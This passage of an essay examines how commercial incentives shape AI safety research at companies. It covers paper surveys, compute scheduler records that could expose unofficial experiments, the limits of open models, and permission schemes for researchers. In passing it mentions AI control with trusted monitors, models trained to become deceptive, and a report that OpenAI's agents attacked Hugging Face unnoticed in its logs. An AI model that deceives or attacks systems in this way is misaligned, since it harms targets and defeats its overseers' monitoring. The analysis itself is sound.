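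Official status also makes the work easier to stop, because managers can cut a team's budget, change its schedule or reassign its members. A volunteer working in a spare evening has no budget to cut. Official status doesn't guarantee resources either, as the Superalignment team was officially recognized and still could not get enough chips.

### Which safety research companies have reasons to do

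Rewards also affect which questions companies study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* considers three commercial reasons to do safety research: it may improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Four of the eleven approaches in the survey account for 69 of its 80 papers. The table gives some examples, with the survey's main reasons for or against each.

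| Approach | Papers | Commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 | May help engineers improve models and attract technical staff |
| Safety evaluations, or tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Help to satisfy regulators and let companies influence the tests |
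| Safety by design, or safer alternatives to current kinds of AI | 2 | A long-term bet that is unlikely to improve current products |
| Model organisms, or simple models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | Could alarm the public and increase legal liability |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Would make AI agents more useful, but nobody may know whom to blame for a failure |

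According to the survey, incentives are likely to stay weak for the last three approaches. Model organisms pose a legal problem because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it releases a product after an experiment shows that the product could deceive people. Meta has faced a similar problem, since a judge cited its own research when she let the states' case proceed.

Incentives do not fully determine what researchers study. Researchers at Anthropic pioneered the study of model organisms despite these drawbacks. The three companies also had no papers on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check code written by a stronger one. According to the survey, this was likely to change if outsiders showed that the approach worked. A researcher whose manager thinks such an idea is hopeless may therefore benefit from somebody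 else's success with it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research at six American universities. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while their attention to problems such as bias in released products declined.

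Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers dealt with a group of serious risks in everyday use, including persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial advice. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise harm from something it sells. This is plausible, but universities do not sell chatbots, and their share was only slightly higher. University researchers may avoid the subject because companies hold the records of how people use their products.

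### Why a missing paper does not prove a veto

Suppose two companies each publish four papers on persuasion by chatbots. At one, researchers proposed four studies and managers approved them all. At the other, researchers proposed 30 and managers refused 26. Their publication records look the same, so an outsider would need a list of the proposals and what happened to each to tell the companies apart.

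A count can also miss existing work. Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems and had published relevant research, but none of it appeared under that heading in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Some papers had a first author from elsewhere, and others didn't contain the search terms. An earlier version of the survey left out still more papers because of problems with the code. Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to classify papers and searched titles and abstracts for key words, so they could have made similar mistakes.

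Companies may also leave research unpublished for security or commercial reasons, or because the researchers do not want to spend weeks writing a paper. Even a complete list of refusals would miss proposals that nobody dared to make. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often managers overrule their staff is a misleading measure of real authority if the staff have learned not to propose projects that would be rejected. If a company's managers never refuse a safety study, they might be very tolerant, or the researchers might be very cautious about what they propose.

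The comparison is more useful when it follows the same subject over time. If a company regularly published research on bias, then stopped after adopting a new review policy while universities continued, the policy would be a plausible cause. Investigators would still need emails, drafts or testimony to show that managers had blocked particular papers.

### What computing records reveal

House could keep his display out of the lab when David Packard returned, but an AI researcher cannot easily hide a large experiment, because it has to run on the company's chips. Companies usually share chips among teams through a scheduler, a program that queues computing jobs and assigns chips to them. Each job is submitted with an account name and the number of chips it requires, and the scheduler can record how long it ran. The company may use these records to charge each team for its share.

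Suppose a team is allocated 1,000 chips for a month. A forbidden experiment that needs 200 chips for the whole month would use a fifth of that allocation, and colleagues would notice the delays even if no manager read the records. Asking an existing model a thousand questions might take eight chips for three hours, or about 0.003 per cent of the allocation. A researcher could add those questions to an approved test without anyone noticing the extra time.

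Access to the model is a separate obstacle. A company can limit an unreleased model to named employees, log each use and prevent anyone from copying it. These restrictions make the model harder to steal, and that may be their only purpose. But a researcher may then need a manager's approval to ask the model even a few questions, and the log may contain both her questions and the model's answers.

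These records show what somebody did more clearly than why. A job named "evaluation" could be an approved test, a forbidden one or a mixture of both. The records are also useful only if somebody looks at them. OpenAI had logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face but, by its own account, did not notice the attack. A hidden safety project might likewise go unnoticed for months, until an unrelated investigation gives managers a reason to search the records.

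The risk of unofficial safety work is hard for a researcher to judge. She may finish the experiment undetected and then be unable to use the result, because showing it to anyone would reveal how she got it.

### What researchers can study with open models

A researcher can avoid some of these controls by using an open model, which its developer lets other people download and run. She can study it on rented chips or at a university, and the company that refused her project has no record of her experiments. How much she can learn this way depends on her research question.

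| Question | Can an open model answer it? |
|---|---|
| How does a model represent an idea such as deception? | Often, since this work does not require the largest models |
| Does safety training remove bad behaviour that researchers have deliberately taught a model? | Yes for that model, though a larger one may respond differently |
| Do several AI agents cooperate or collude in a simulation? | Yes, but products in real use may behave differently |
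| Can a company's unreleased model help someone to build a weapon? | No, because the answer depends on that particular model |
| Does a popular chatbot make some of its users more isolated? | No, because this requires information about those users |

Computing power is only part of the explanation. A university could have plenty of chips and still be unable to answer the last question. Strauss and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that only the companies hold, including users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. Companies sometimes share such data with academics, but often under tight restrictions, and they may require approval before publication. A researcher who moves to a university to escape a manager's veto can therefore still have work blocked by the company that supplies the data.

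Open models are most useful when the disputed claim is general. If managers say that a certain kind of training could never make a model deceptive, one open model that becomes deceptive after such training would prove them wrong. But it would not show that the company's own model was deceptive. Managers could reply that their model is different, and only someone with access to it could check.

Working on an open model at home can still be risky for an employee. Her contract may give the company rights over research related to her job, and her choice of experiment may reveal something confidential. For example, if she tests an unusual design just before her employer announces it, competitors may guess where the idea came from. People outside the company do not face these risks, and they may answer a safety question even if the employee who first asked it obeys an order to stop.

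### Permission instead of secrecy

A company can remove much of the need for secrecy by letting researchers choose some of their own projects. Under one such arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the researcher can begin without approval, but the manager may stop the project later if he is willing to bear the cost. If stopping it would cost the company 5, the manager would do so to gain 10 but not to gain 3. The researcher would therefore be safe from minor objections, and the company could still prevent a serious loss.

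A manager can achieve something similar by building a reputation for interfering only in important matters. He has to let some projects continue that he would rather stop, so that his staff will trust him next time. Frequent reorganisations make such trust difficult, because someone who has had three bosses in three months cannot know how the next one will behave.

The nearest documented example at an AI developer is Google's practice of letting staff spend part of their time on their own ideas, which may have covered Daniel De Freitas's early work on the LaMDA chatbot. But the chatbot was a potential product, so Google might not have been as tolerant of a side project that measured the harm done by its search engine.

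Managers may be less tolerant of unofficial research into a product's dangers than of other unofficial projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that managers are most willing to give up decisions that matter a lot to the researcher and little to themselves, but a study of a product's dangers may matter a great deal to both. Companies are therefore likely to offer freedom on harmless subjects first, which would do little for the researchers who have the strongest reason to work in secret.

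Permission alone may also not be enough. In the earlier illustration, the safety researcher valued her project at 2 and faced a penalty of 6 and a cost of 3. If the company promised not to punish her, she would still stop, because 2 is less than 3. For her to continue, the company would also have to give her paid hours or chips, or count the work in her performance review. The interviews by Rakova and colleagues also suggest this, since employers often tolerated the volunteers' work but the volunteers got little credit for it.

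Under a workable rule, a company could reserve a small number of chips for safety questions that staff choose themselves, and require staff to register each project so that others know about it. Managers would still need the power to stop a dangerous experiment, such as one that produced instructions for making a weapon. They could give their reasons in writing and let someone outside the product team hear an appeal. The company would also have to protect the reserve when chips became scarce, since a public promise alone did not secure enough chips for the Superalignment team.
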